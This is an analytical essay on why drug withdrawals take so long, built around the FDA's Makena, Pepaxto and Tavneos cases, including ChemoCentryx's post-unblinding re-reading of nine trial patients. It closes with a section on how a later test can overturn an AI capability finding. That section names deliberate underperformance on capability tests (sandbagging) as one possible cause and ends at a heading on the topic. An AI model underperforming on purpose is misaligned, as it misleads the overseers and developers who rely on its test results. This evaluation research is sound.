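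According to Tobolowsky and Butler, the company filed its appeal 28 days after the notice, the FDA's drug centre replied on day 63, and the two sides met online for two hours on day 87. The decision came on day 231, 23 February 2024. All the exchanges between the parties therefore took place within three months, and the other 144 days (62% of the total) passed between the meeting and the decision.

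The commissioner had asked Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's separate centre for biologics, to decide the appeal. Marks found that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit and that Pepaxto had not been shown to be safe or effective. Oncopeptides had suggested keeping the drug on the market, perhaps for a narrower group of patients, while it ran more studies. Marks replied that this went against Congress's intent, and that the only question was whether the drug should stay on the market as approved. Covis had made nearly the same proposal for Makena, so future sponsors can expect little from such an offer.

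Pepaxto's formal stage was about 22 months shorter than Makena's, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new procedure. The cancer drug Avastin lost its breast cancer indication in 2011 after 11 months under the old rules, only about 3 months longer than Pepaxto took. Makena's delay included a two-year wait for a hearing, and the Avastin case suggests that the FDA could have held one sooner without a new law.

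Pepaxto was also an unusually easy case. The advisory committee had already met, so the company had no right to another meeting, and Tobolowsky and Butler think this shortened the process. The company had also stopped selling the drug already, so it had less to gain from delay.

The stage before the FDA's notice still has no deadline. The agency proposed withdrawing Makena 19 months after PROLONG's results. For Pepaxto, the equivalent stage lasted more than 23 months, counted from the public warning. The FDA may have spent some of that time waiting for Congress to finish the law, but if a regulator takes two years to start a seven-month procedure, the whole process still takes more than two and a half years.

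### Tavneos and the nine patients

Tavneos treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys or lungs. Doctors usually treat it with drugs that suppress the immune system, along with steroids such as prednisone. Tavneos's developer, ChemoCentryx, hoped patients taking it would need far less prednisone. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx for $3.7 billion in 2022, a year after the FDA approved the drug.

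The approval depended on one trial, ADVOCATE, which compared Tavneos with a gradually reduced course of prednisone in 331 patients. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received judged whether the patient was in remission after 26 weeks and still in remission after 52. In 2016 the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that it would not consider approval unless the company showed that Tavneos was better than prednisone at week 52.

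According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), which draws on the company's own emails, the contractor running the trial locked the database and unblinded it on 5 November 2019. Selected staff could then see which treatment each patient had received. Three days later ChemoCentryx learned that Tavneos had missed its target. The p-value was 0.1025, above the limit of 0.05. If the two treatments were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time.

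The next day the chief medical officer told the director of biostatistics to check the result, adding, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." The contractor checked the data and found nothing wrong. The two men then searched the unblinded data for patients without active disease whom the committee had classed as not in remission. They chose nine, six from the Tavneos group and three from the prednisone group. Before sending the cases back, they had a consultant calculate the p-value assuming that five of the six Tavneos patients would move into sustained remission, which made the result statistically significant.

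The committee's chair, who did not know which treatment each patient had received, reclassified five of the six. Five patients are about 3% of the Tavneos group. ChemoCentryx locked the database again on 20 November and reported a p-value of 0.0132 to the FDA. The company did not mention the first lock or the first result, even when the FDA asked in December 2020 about the dates of unblinding.

The FDA had found the decision difficult even without knowing any of this. Its advisers voted only 10 to 8 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The main review team recommended against approval, but more senior officials overruled it, partly because patients with this disease had few alternatives.

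As with rofecoxib, a lawsuit revealed the missing information. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud, and on 29 May 2025 their lawyers filed an expert report by Marc Walton that described the re-reading of the nine cases. The court dismissed the lawsuit in August, but the FDA had already written to Amgen on 23 July asking for a full account.

The FDA asked Amgen on 16 January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen refused on 28 January, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. In late April the FDA formally proposed withdrawal on two statutory grounds, lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness and untrue statements in the application. Amgen asked for a hearing on 1 June.

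### Were the corrections legitimate?

Amgen argues that the nine changes corrected real mistakes. Under the trial's rules, a patient who had taken steroids for another illness, such as asthma, could still count as being in remission, but the committee had applied this rule to some patients and not others. Amgen (2026) adds that ChemoCentryx and the contractor had noticed four of the nine cases in October 2019, before anyone knew the results, but failed to send them back. In another case, someone had entered the data wrongly.

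Some of these probably were mistakes, but ChemoCentryx's search for them mainly covered patients with no active disease whom the committee had classed as not in remission. The search could turn failures into successes but would not detect mistakes in the other direction. None of the three prednisone patients could have affected the week-52 result, because two had left the trial early and one had taken too many steroids. In October 2019 the chief medical officer had treated one of the Tavneos patients as a failure, and he reconsidered only after he had seen the results. The FDA's objection therefore holds even if all nine changes were correct.

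Amgen's answer was to have all 331 cases read again. It hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which also re-examined the rosiglitazone trial, and kept its reviewers from seeing the earlier decisions or the treatment groups. The FDA had already refused to accept this as a solution. Its statistical argument is that each extra analysis gives an ineffective drug another chance to succeed. If a drug has no effect and the company gets *k* independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false success is

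1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is about 10% for two tests and 14% for three. Re-readings of the same trial are not independent, so the real increase is smaller. Amgen's statistician argues that one blinded reading of every case by a new committee creates no such problem. Duke's re-reading does avoid the worst flaw of the 2019 one, because nobody chose which patients to look at again.

Duke's result makes this dispute less important. At week 52, 61.4% of the Tavneos patients were in sustained remission, against 52.4% on prednisone. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Amgen puts the gap at 9.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 19.9. Amgen reports a one-sided p-value of 0.0282, above the 0.025 limit. The two-sided equivalent, which can be compared with the earlier p-values, is about 0.056.

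| Reading of the trial | Who chose the cases | Two-sided p-value at week 52 | Better than prednisone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2019 | Everyone in the trial | 0.1025 | Not shown |
| Nine cases re-read, November 2019 | ChemoCentryx staff who had seen the results | 0.0132 | Claimed |
| Duke, 2026 | Everyone in the trial | About 0.056 | Not shown |

So even the re-reading that Amgen commissioned did not meet the condition the FDA set in 2016. Amgen relies on the weaker conclusion of non-inferiority, which means that Tavneos was not worse than prednisone by more than a margin fixed in advance (here 20 percentage points). At week 26, 67.1% of one group and 68.1% of the other were in remission, although Amgen's documents are inconsistent about which group had which figure.

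Non-inferiority could still matter to patients. Amgen says that the typical patient on Tavneos took over 80% less steroid, and long-term steroid use can cause diabetes, fractures and infections. It also cites more than 20 studies of patients in ordinary care, though most had no randomised comparison group. This is a reasonable argument for a drug that reduces steroid use, but the FDA approved Tavneos on different evidence.

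A new trial could settle the question. When the FDA approved the drug, it required a study of 300 patients, mainly to examine safety. The study had enrolled 21 patients by the time of the sponsor's latest annual report.

### Liver injuries

The FDA argues that a drug with no demonstrated benefit has nothing to outweigh its risks, though it does not cite safety as a ground for withdrawal. By October 2024 it had found 76 cases of liver injury with a possible or probable link to Tavneos. Of these patients, 54 were hospitalized, eight died, and seven had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts inside the liver disappear. When it approved the drug, the FDA knew about the general risk to the liver but not about this condition.

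Most of the cases were in Japan (MedCity News, 2026). Amgen counted 31 reports of vanishing bile duct syndrome worldwide by January 2026, 27 of them from Japan and none from the United States or the European Union. It suggests that genetic differences may play a part and that the Japanese label gave less detailed instructions on liver tests.

By Amgen's account, the FDA was slow to warn people. The company proposed adding the condition to the American label in April 2024. The agency asked for more information that October and received it in November, but took no action until it issued a safety warning on 31 March 2026. By then it had already asked Amgen to withdraw the drug. Amgen changed the label itself in May 2026, 25 months after its first proposal. The warning did not depend on how anyone read ADVOCATE, so doctors could have had it while the argument about effectiveness continued.

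### Europe moved faster

The European Medicines Agency, starting from largely the same facts, was reviewing the drug by 30 January 2026. Its scientific committee recommended revoking the authorisation in late June, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen hands in data package in hopes of FDA hearing*, and the European Union formally revoked it in early August. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) describes the regulators' criticism of the trial. *Avacopan wird in der EU verboten* (2026), from the independent German drug bulletin Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen, reports that the agency considered later data and further analyses of ADVOCATE insufficient to prove a benefit.

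In September Britain chose a phased withdrawal. Doctors there can no longer start anyone on Tavneos, but current patients have until 1 March 2027 to move to another treatment, according to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK* (2026). Japan kept the drug on sale with stronger warnings.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had retracted its paper on ADVOCATE in June at the request of two authors, who said nobody had told them about the nine changes. The retraction did not affect the drug's legal status, but it removed the main published support for a treatment doctors were still prescribing.

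Tavneos remained on sale in the United States. Amgen's (2026) third-quarter results, published on 3 November, show that sales volume had fallen by only 9% in a year, and the company said it was still engaging with the FDA. The agency did not appear to have ruled on the request for a hearing. The commissioner makes that decision, and *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee for the post in November. Analysts told Gardner they did not expect this to disrupt the agency. But the head of the drug centre who had asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos left in May, so different officials will have to finish the case.

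### The three timelines

| | Makena | Pepaxto | Tavneos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | February 2011, accelerated | February 2021, accelerated | October 2021, ordinary |
| First strong contrary evidence | March 2019 | July 2021 | November 2019 inside the company, mid-2025 for the FDA |
| First agency action | October 2019, advisory committee | July 2021, public warning | July 2025, request for information |
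| Formal proposal to withdraw | October 2020 | July 2023 | April 2026 |
| Final decision | April 2023 | February 2024 | None by mid-November 2026 |
| Contrary evidence to decision | 49 months | 31 months | 16 months so far, from the FDA's first letter |
| Proposal to decision | 30 months | 7.6 months | Nearly 7 months so far |
| Time on sale after the evidence reached the FDA | 49 months | About 3 months | 16 months so far |

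Pepaxto kept its approval for 31 months after the bad result, but patients could buy it for only about three of those months because the company stopped selling it. Makena and Tavneos stayed available while they were approved.

ChemoCentryx had the unfavourable analysis of Tavneos almost two years before the drug was approved, and patients have been taking it for five years. The case looks short only because it is timed from when the FDA found out. A faster withdrawal procedure would have saved little of the total time. An earlier and more complete answer to the FDA's question about unblinding would probably have kept the drug off the market.

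Other disputes have lasted much longer. BioSpace (2026) mentions one over certain women's health drugs that seemed to end in May 2026 after 23 years. The FDA then postponed the decision's effective date by three months to consider objections.

### What patients took in the meantime

The best figures on the consequences of delay come from cancer drugs. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) used the health records of 4,342 patients with advanced cancer to examine five accelerated approvals that sponsors gave up after a confirmatory trial failed. All five were for drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, and the median time from approval to withdrawal was 46 months.

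Between approval and withdrawal, 1,361 of the eligible treatment starts (26.1%) used a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn. The share fell from 35.5% before the negative trial was published to 15.7% between its publication and the withdrawal. Many doctors therefore changed their practice without waiting for the FDA, but others did not.

The pattern varied a lot between cancers.

| Cancer and drug | Months from published trial to withdrawal | Share of starts before publication | Share of starts after publication |
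|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, pembrolizumab | 37 | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| Bladder, atezolizumab | 36 | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Liver, nivolumab | 22 | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Breast, atezolizumab | 3 | 24.1% | 8.6% |

The fifth indication, nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, does not fit the table, because its withdrawal came four months before the trial's publication.

In the four indications above, 1,232 treatment starts used the drug before its withdrawal. Based on the shares in each period, roughly 420 of them, or about a third, came after publication of the negative trial. Withdrawing every indication on the day of publication would have prevented these, but only an earlier trial result could have prevented the rest. For stomach cancer, by contrast, about 86 of the 101 starts came during the three-year gap between publication and withdrawal.

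The figures have limits. Parikh and colleagues could study only five of the 15 cancer indications withdrawn for lack of benefit since 2009. The three drugs involved also kept other approvals, so doctors could still legally prescribe them for the same cancer after the withdrawal. A drug that shows no advantage over standard treatment may not have harmed some of these patients, although they still paid for it, had its side effects and perhaps gave up another treatment.

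During the dispute over Tavneos, Americans taking the drug would have roughly 90 serious liver injuries in the ten months from the FDA's request in January to mid-November. This estimate applies Amgen's worldwide rate of about 31 reports of serious liver injury per 1,000 patient-years to the approximately 3,500 Americans taking the drug in February 2026. The true American number is probably lower because the worst cases cluster in Japan, and the drug did not necessarily cause every reported injury. Without Tavneos, most patients would have taken more steroids, which have dangers of their own.

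### The case for taking time

Patients who rely on a drug have the strongest reason to want a careful procedure. People with ANCA-associated vasculitis can lose their kidneys in a relapse, and a patient doing well on Tavneos has little to gain from a statistical argument about nine other people. The FDA received 143 comments on its proposal from patients, carers and health professionals, according to the Vasculitis Foundation (2026), a patient group. The foundation asked the agency in September for a public hearing, and another group said that withdrawal would do patients lasting harm.

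These are better reasons to plan a withdrawal carefully than to postpone the decision. Britain's six-month transition protects current patients without exposing new ones, and the 90-day wind-down for phenformin in 1977 had the same purpose. Patients also can't tell from their own experience whether Tavneos kept them well, because most of them took other powerful drugs with it.

Time can also improve the evidence. When the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, nobody outside ChemoCentryx and its contractors had reread all the cases. Six months later the FDA had Duke's results, which suggest that the drug is about as good as prednisone and may be somewhat better. Those results don't support the original claim, but they make it less likely that the drug is worthless. An immediate withdrawal would have left the commissioner and doctors with less information. With Makena, by contrast, no new trial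 changed the answer in the four years after PROLONG.

The remaining argument is fairness to the sponsor, and the FDA's conduct gives Amgen some support for it. The agency gave Amgen seven business days to decide whether to give up the approval and its right to a hearing. It accused the company of making untrue statements only after Amgen refused, although the agency had known the facts for months. Its public notice also listed the identification numbers and treatment groups of the nine patients while Duke's reviewers were still supposed to be blinded. Amgen says it confirmed that the reviewers had not seen this information. The company also objects that Walton, the shareholders' expert, relied on only one of the two days of the chief medical officer's testimony. This account comes from Amgen, which has the most to lose, but a hearing could test it, and courts have overturned FDA withdrawals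 for poor notice and the lack of a hearing.

A drug does not have to stay on unrestricted sale during a fair hearing. Britain stopped new patients from starting Tavneos in a single step. In the United States, the stricter distribution limits apply only to a drug that the FDA considers effective, so the agency can hardly impose them on Tavneos while arguing that nobody has shown it works. Emergency suspension requires an imminent hazard, and the FDA has not claimed one. Unless Amgen agrees to restrictions short of withdrawal, American doctors can keep starting new patients on Tavneos until the commissioner issues a final order.

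## What do drug companies gain from delay?

Amgen can keep selling Tavneos while the FDA decides whether to withdraw its approval. Amgen (2026) reported $459 million in Tavneos sales for 2025, including $423 million (92%) in the United States, or about $35 million a month. Makena's approval lasted 30 months after the FDA proposed to withdraw it, and Pepaxto's lasted 7.6 months. At the 2025 rate, Tavneos would bring in about $1.06 billion in the United States over 30 months and about $270 million over 7.6 months.

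These figures are revenue, not profit, and Amgen does not report profit for individual drugs. In 2025, its company-wide adjusted operating profit was about 46% of product sales, and making and supplying the products cost about 18%. At the average profit margin, Tavneos would earn roughly $16 million a month in the United States. Amgen probably gains more than that from each extra month on the market, because losing one small drug would not reduce its spending on research or head offices by much. If losing Tavneos saved only the cost of making and supplying it, the gain would be about $29 million.

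The dispute has slowed the drug's growth but has not yet hurt sales much. Amgen (2026) reported US sales of $114 million for the first quarter of 2026, when the FDA asked for a voluntary withdrawal. Sales rose to $143 million in the second quarter and fell to $105 million in the third, according to Amgen's August and November results. They averaged about $40 million a month over the nine months, more than in 2025. Analysts at Truist Securities had expected worldwide sales of about $600 million for the year, BioSpace reported in February, but by September the drug was on course for about $500 million.

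Tavneos still brings in only about 1% of Amgen's revenue, and its chief executive has called it "a very small product", but its future sales matter more to the company. BioSpace reports forecasts of between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion a year at the peak. Amgen also valued its Tavneos assets at $2.4 billion at the end of March, nearly all of it tied to the American market, and would probably have to write off most of that sum if it lost the approval. A write-off would take no new cash, since Amgen paid for ChemoCentryx in 2022, but it would show investors that the purchase went badly. Amgen may also believe that the drug works. Its request for a hearing doesn't show whether it does, because a company that only wanted the revenue would ask for one too.

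### The company runs the study that could end its sales

The sponsor usually pays for the decisive trial, helps design it and sees the results before the regulator does. This gives it chances to mislead, as ChemoCentryx's handling of nine patients and the heart attacks missing from Merck's VIGOR paper suggest. Amgen told the FDA that ChemoCentryx's actions would not have fitted Amgen's own approach, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* (2026), which summarises a report by Ars Technica.

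An honest sponsor also has an advantage, because it decides when to stop collecting evidence. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model this in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). In their model, a company pays for research that gradually reveals whether its product is good, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The regulator wants to approve only good products, but the company profits from approval either way, so it prefers to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to win approval.

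Suppose, as a simplified example, that 30 of every 100 candidate drugs work, research is free, and the regulator approves any drug that is at least 50% likely to work. Companies can then design their research so that 60 drugs reach exactly 50%, and the regulator approves all 60, though 30 are useless. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a 90% standard, companies must do more research, and about 33 drugs pass, of which only 3 are useless. All 30 good drugs still pass, but only because research is free in this example. When research is expensive, a strict standard makes companies abandon some good drugs. For this reason, Henry and Ottaviani find that leaving control with the company can be better for society when evidence is expensive enough.

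Once a drug is on sale, its sponsor has much less reason to do more research. Let *s* be the drug's annual sales now, *c* its sales if a new trial confirms the benefit, and *q* the probability that the trial succeeds. If a failed trial ended sales at once, and the sponsor could otherwise go on selling indefinitely, the trial would be worth running only if

*q* × *c* > *s*, or *q* > *s*/*c*,

even before counting what the trial costs. If confirmation would double sales, the sponsor needs a 50% chance of success. If it would add only 20%, the sponsor needs an 83% chance. Companies with the weakest drugs therefore have the most reason to put off the trial that patients most need.

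Sales do not stop as soon as a trial fails, so the sponsor has less to fear from a failure. If a regulator speeds up withdrawal after failed trials and changes nothing else, sponsors of doubtful drugs have a stronger reason to finish their trials late.

### What the public pays before the benefit is confirmed

Public insurance makes delay more profitable. Medicaid generally has to cover FDA-approved drugs, and Medicare has to cover certain classes, including cancer drugs, even if nobody has yet confirmed that they help patients.

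*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Before and After Confirmation of Benefit* (Skydel, Egilman and colleagues, 2022) covers 37 of the 38 drugs that first received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. Medicare and Medicaid had spent $67.9 billion on these drugs by the end of 2020. About a quarter of that, $16.9 billion, paid for drugs while the benefit behind their original approval was still unconfirmed. This included $11.1 billion spent on drugs before they converted to ordinary approval and $5.8 billion on drugs that had not converted.

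That figure includes spending on all of each drug's uses, because the data don't separate them. The cancer drug nivolumab accounts for about $6.0 billion of the $11.1 billion, and the FDA approved it for many other cancers while its first approval was still waiting for confirmation. When Skydel and colleagues counted only spending before each drug gained a second indication, the total for all 37 fell from $67.9 billion to $8.7 billion. But the study left out the private Medicare plans that covered 39% of beneficiaries in 2020. Spending on unconfirmed uses was probably well below $16.9 billion but still several billion dollars.

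The study also contains some evidence that confirmation increases a drug's sales. Median spending per drug was $35 million a year before conversion and $199 million afterwards. By the formula above, an increase of that size would make a trial worthwhile even if its chance of success were only 18%. But sales of a new drug usually grow anyway, and 17 of the 22 converted drugs had also gained new indications, so confirmation caused only part of the increase. The FDA did little to hurry the sponsors. It allowed a median of 49 months for the confirmatory trials, although the drugs that converted took a median of only 28.

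### Why most sponsors give way

Even so, sponsors rarely contest a withdrawal to the end. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the approvals had ended for 31 of them. Only two, Avastin for breast cancer and Pepaxto, needed a formal hearing or appeal. In the other 29 (94%), the sponsor gave up the indication without one. Some of these withdrawals were not entirely voluntary, since sponsors often acted after talks with the FDA or a negative advisory committee vote.

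Many of these sponsors had little to lose. Atezolizumab and durvalumab, for example, lost their bladder cancer indications but stayed on sale for other uses. Tavneos has only one approved use, so Amgen would lose the whole product if that approval were withdrawn. Companies also gain less from delay when doctors prescribe the drug less. In Parikh and colleagues' study of withdrawn cancer indications, doctors' use of the drugs fell by more than half after the bad trial results appeared, while the approvals were still in place.

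A large company also has to deal with the FDA again, since it may have dozens of drugs under review and will need the agency's advice and trust on each. Oncopeptides, which fought to keep Pepaxto's approval, had no other drug on the market. But Genentech, which had many, fought to keep Avastin's breast cancer indication too, so portfolio size at most partly explains which companies fight.

Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent when a drug injures people. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over Vioxx, nearly twice the drug's 2003 sales. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a brand-name drug's label does not generally protect the company from claims that the warning was inadequate. A drug that simply doesn't work is less of a legal risk because harm is harder to prove. For example, a woman who took Makena and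 gave birth early can't easily prove that she would have done better without it.

### The regulator's own reasons to wait

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence depends on what audiences such as Congress, doctors, companies, scientists and patient groups believe about its competence and its commitment to protecting patients. Companies often do what the agency asks without a formal order because they respect its judgment or fear its displeasure. This helps explain why so many sponsors gave up their cancer indications after a discussion.

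The same reputation can make a mistake harder to admit. Carpenter describes a long-standing imbalance inside the agency, where the offices that review new drugs had more standing than the staff who monitored drugs already on sale. Proposing to withdraw a drug amounts to telling the reviewers' colleagues and the public that the approval was wrong, and it can make people doubt the agency's other approvals.

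Approval and withdrawal also expose officials to different complaints. If the FDA delays a good new drug, the patients it would have helped often never learn what they missed, but if it approves a harmful one, journalists can find the victims. This makes officials cautious before approval. Once a drug is on sale, the people who believe it helps them are easy to find and have a lot to lose, while those taking a useless drug usually don't know it, so the same caution can delay a withdrawal.

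Amgen supported its request for a hearing with accounts from patients who had reduced their steroids while taking Tavneos, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*. Skydel and colleagues list suggested reasons why the FDA has rarely withdrawn unconfirmed indications, including resistance from patients and doctors and the amount of evidence the agency needs.

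Officials can admit an error more easily if someone else caused it. In the Tavneos case, they can say that ChemoCentryx withheld the first analysis, which is less embarrassing than saying that senior staff were wrong to overrule the review team. A past scandal can also make the FDA act sooner. After the criticism over rofecoxib, it had good reason not to look slow on rosiglitazone, and it restricted that drug while the evidence was still in dispute.

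### Five ways to change the incentives

The main proposals for reducing the gain from delay act on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial under way before approval | How soon the answer arrives | Can delay a useful drug, and enrolment may still stall |
| Approval that lapses | What happens if nobody acts | The regulator may renew out of habit |
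| Lower price until confirmation | How much the sponsor earns while it waits | May discourage companies from developing drugs |
| Fines | What it costs to break the rules | Legal caps are small compared with sales |
| Independent re-analysis | Who interprets the data | Cannot repair a missing or badly designed trial |

The best evidence for starting trials early comes from Tibau and colleagues. Among the 31 withdrawn indications, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. For a drug that sells as well as Tavneos, the extra three and a half years would bring in about $1.5 billion in American sales. The groups are small and their ranges overlap widely, so the true difference could be much smaller. An early start also does not guarantee quick results. Makena's confirmatory trial, PROLONG, began enrolling women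 in 2009, more than a year before the drug's approval, but did not produce results until 2019.

A regulator could reserve its strictest terms for the approvals most likely to fail. Tibau and colleagues scored each drug's early results on a scale of clinical benefit from the European Society for Medical Oncology. The odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for drugs with low scores, although the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3). But 86 of the 130 indications they could score had low scores, so the strict terms would apply to about two-thirds of approvals.

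If an approval expires on a fixed date, the sponsor can't keep earning money after that date by delaying the trial. To keep selling the drug, it has to run the trial, even if success is unlikely. Europe's conditional authorisations come close to this, though the dispute over renewing Translarna's shows how long the process can take.

Lower prices would reduce the reward for waiting without taking the drug away from anyone. Skydel and colleagues discuss proposals to tie the rebates companies pay to the quality of the evidence, exempt unconfirmed drugs from mandatory coverage, and recover payments after a failed trial. A 20% price cut would have saved up to $3.4 billion of the $16.9 billion. In the earlier example, where confirmation adds 20% to sales, the same cut would lower the chance of success a sponsor needs from 83% to 67%. The main objection is that companies might develop drugs more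 slowly or avoid accelerated approval, a concern Skydel and colleagues raise about letting Medicare and Medicaid refuse to pay.

A halt on new patients, like Britain's for Tavneos, also limits the sponsor's income, because sales growth depends heavily on people starting the drug. It could prevent much of the harm too. According to BioSpace, the fatal liver cases in Amgen's safety data all arose within 90 days of the first dose, so patients who have taken the drug for a year seem to face a much lower risk of fatal liver injury than new ones.

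Fines deter delay only if they are large compared with the sales a company keeps by delaying. Section 333 of title 21 of the U.S. Code caps the civil penalty for failing to carry out a required safety study at $10 million in a single proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. U.S. sales of Tavneos reached that amount about every nine days in 2025. Criminal cases can cost far more. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs. But the plea came years after the conduct, and the whole settlement was less than Avandia's sales in 2006.

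With independent re-analysis, a company still earns revenue during a delay, but the people who profit from the drug no longer interpret the data. The Duke Clinical Research Institute has now re-analysed data for rosiglitazone and Tavneos. The rosiglitazone result favoured the sponsor, while the Tavneos result did not support the original claim, even though Amgen had paid for the work. Two re-analyses are a small sample, but they suggest that a sponsor's funding need not determine the result if the reviewers are blinded and look at every case. The Tavneos re-analysis came more than six years after the trial ended. The FDA could have had a similar check before approval if it had known that the company had reopened the data, and the check would have cost very little compared with a month of sales.

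## How can a later test overturn an AI capability finding?

Tavneos did not change between the two readings of its trial, so any difference in the result came from the reading. A second test of an AI model is harder to interpret because, by the time someone runs it, the developer may have updated the model or rewritten its capability threshold, and engineers may have built better software around the model.

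Suppose a developer reports in January that a model is below a capability threshold, and a September test puts it above. There are five possible explanations, and only some mean the January finding was wrong.

| Explanation for the later result | Was the first finding wrong? |
|---|---|
| Better elicitation of the same model | Yes. The model had the ability and the test missed it. |
| The model underperformed in the first test | Yes, for the same reason. |
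| The developer updated the model | No. The finding was about the old version and doesn't cover the new one. |
| New tools or surroundings | Usually not, unless the first testers could have used the same tools. |
| A changed threshold or scoring rule | Not by the old rule, unless the change corrects a mistake. |

More than one explanation can apply at once. A developer that keeps a copy of the January model can tell some of them apart by running the September test on both versions. If both cross the threshold, the update isn't responsible for the new finding. If only the updated version does, the update probably is.

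### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do because elicitation is never complete. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but a failure may come from a poor set-up or bad luck.

Bad luck matters a lot when evaluators make only a few attempts. Suppose that a model tries a task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

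*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is no more than about 26%. With 30 failures the limit falls to about 10%, and with 300 it falls to 1%. A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, but someone who let it try 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. These limits also apply only to the prompt, tools and budget that the evaluators used, and a different set-up could have a much higher success rate.

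A second calculation gives the probability that a below-threshold finding is wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 similar models are really above the threshold, and that the test detects 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. It then catches 14 of the 20 and misses 6. The other 80 models are correctly found to be below, which makes 86 negative results, of which 6 are wrong:

6 ÷ (6 + 80) ≈ 7%.

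The answer depends heavily on both inputs, which are assumptions. If the test detects only 40% of the models above the threshold, the chance that a negative result is wrong rises to 13%. If it still detects 70% but half of the models are above the threshold, the chance is 23%. The share of models above the threshold will probably grow as new models become more capable, so a negative result from the same test would become less reliable each year. Repeating the test may not help much, since it will probably miss the same models for the same reasons.

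A test result is usually a lower bound on a model's ability, but it can overstate that ability if the model exploited a flaw in the test or if the answers were in its training data. Some published figures are extrapolations from test results, and these can be too high or too low.

### Larger budgets for the same model

The best recent measurements of the elicitation gap come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI has focused on cybersecurity tasks and on how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how long the model can work on a problem.

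Evaluators could once set a modest token limit without losing much, because most models stopped making progress early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, tested older and newer models with far higher limits than usual. In AISI's tests, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a fixed limit miss more of what models can do as the models improve.

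Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If a developer set its threshold at 20%, this model would be below it on the smaller budget and above it on the larger one.

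Individual runs are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. But a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, and every further gain of a few points costs twice as much as the last.

In a May 2026 test, AISI set a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could measure how quickly models were improving under the same conditions. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit "understates what frontier models can do", but without it the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the trend. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A test that works well for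 tracking progress can therefore be a poor basis for finding that a model falls below a capability threshold.

In 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that models that fail without tools often succeed with better support. METR reported in the same year that, for some tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than switching to another version of the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises this work and argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits how the testers elicited it describes only one test configuration.

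Later results suggest that the elicitation gap varies a great deal. In January 2026 METR moved its tests to new software and ran the same models on the same tasks in both set-ups. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which each model fails half the time. For OpenAI's o3, the estimate on an older set of tasks was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On a newer set, it was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other. The set-up mattered somewhat for o3 and GPT-4o, and hardly at all for the other models. AISI also notes that, in METR's results, very large budgets do not seem to help with every kind of software task. A developer therefore can't add a standard allowance for the gap to its test results.

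Testers can more easily find out why two results differ if the first testers recorded what they did, but academic researchers often don't. Of the papers on reasoning models (which can work through a problem at length before answering) that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full, only 21.2% stated whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. The papers cover medicine, law and similar subjects rather than developers' threshold tests, but the same omission in a threshold test would make a later reversal hard to explain.

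### Models that underperform when tested

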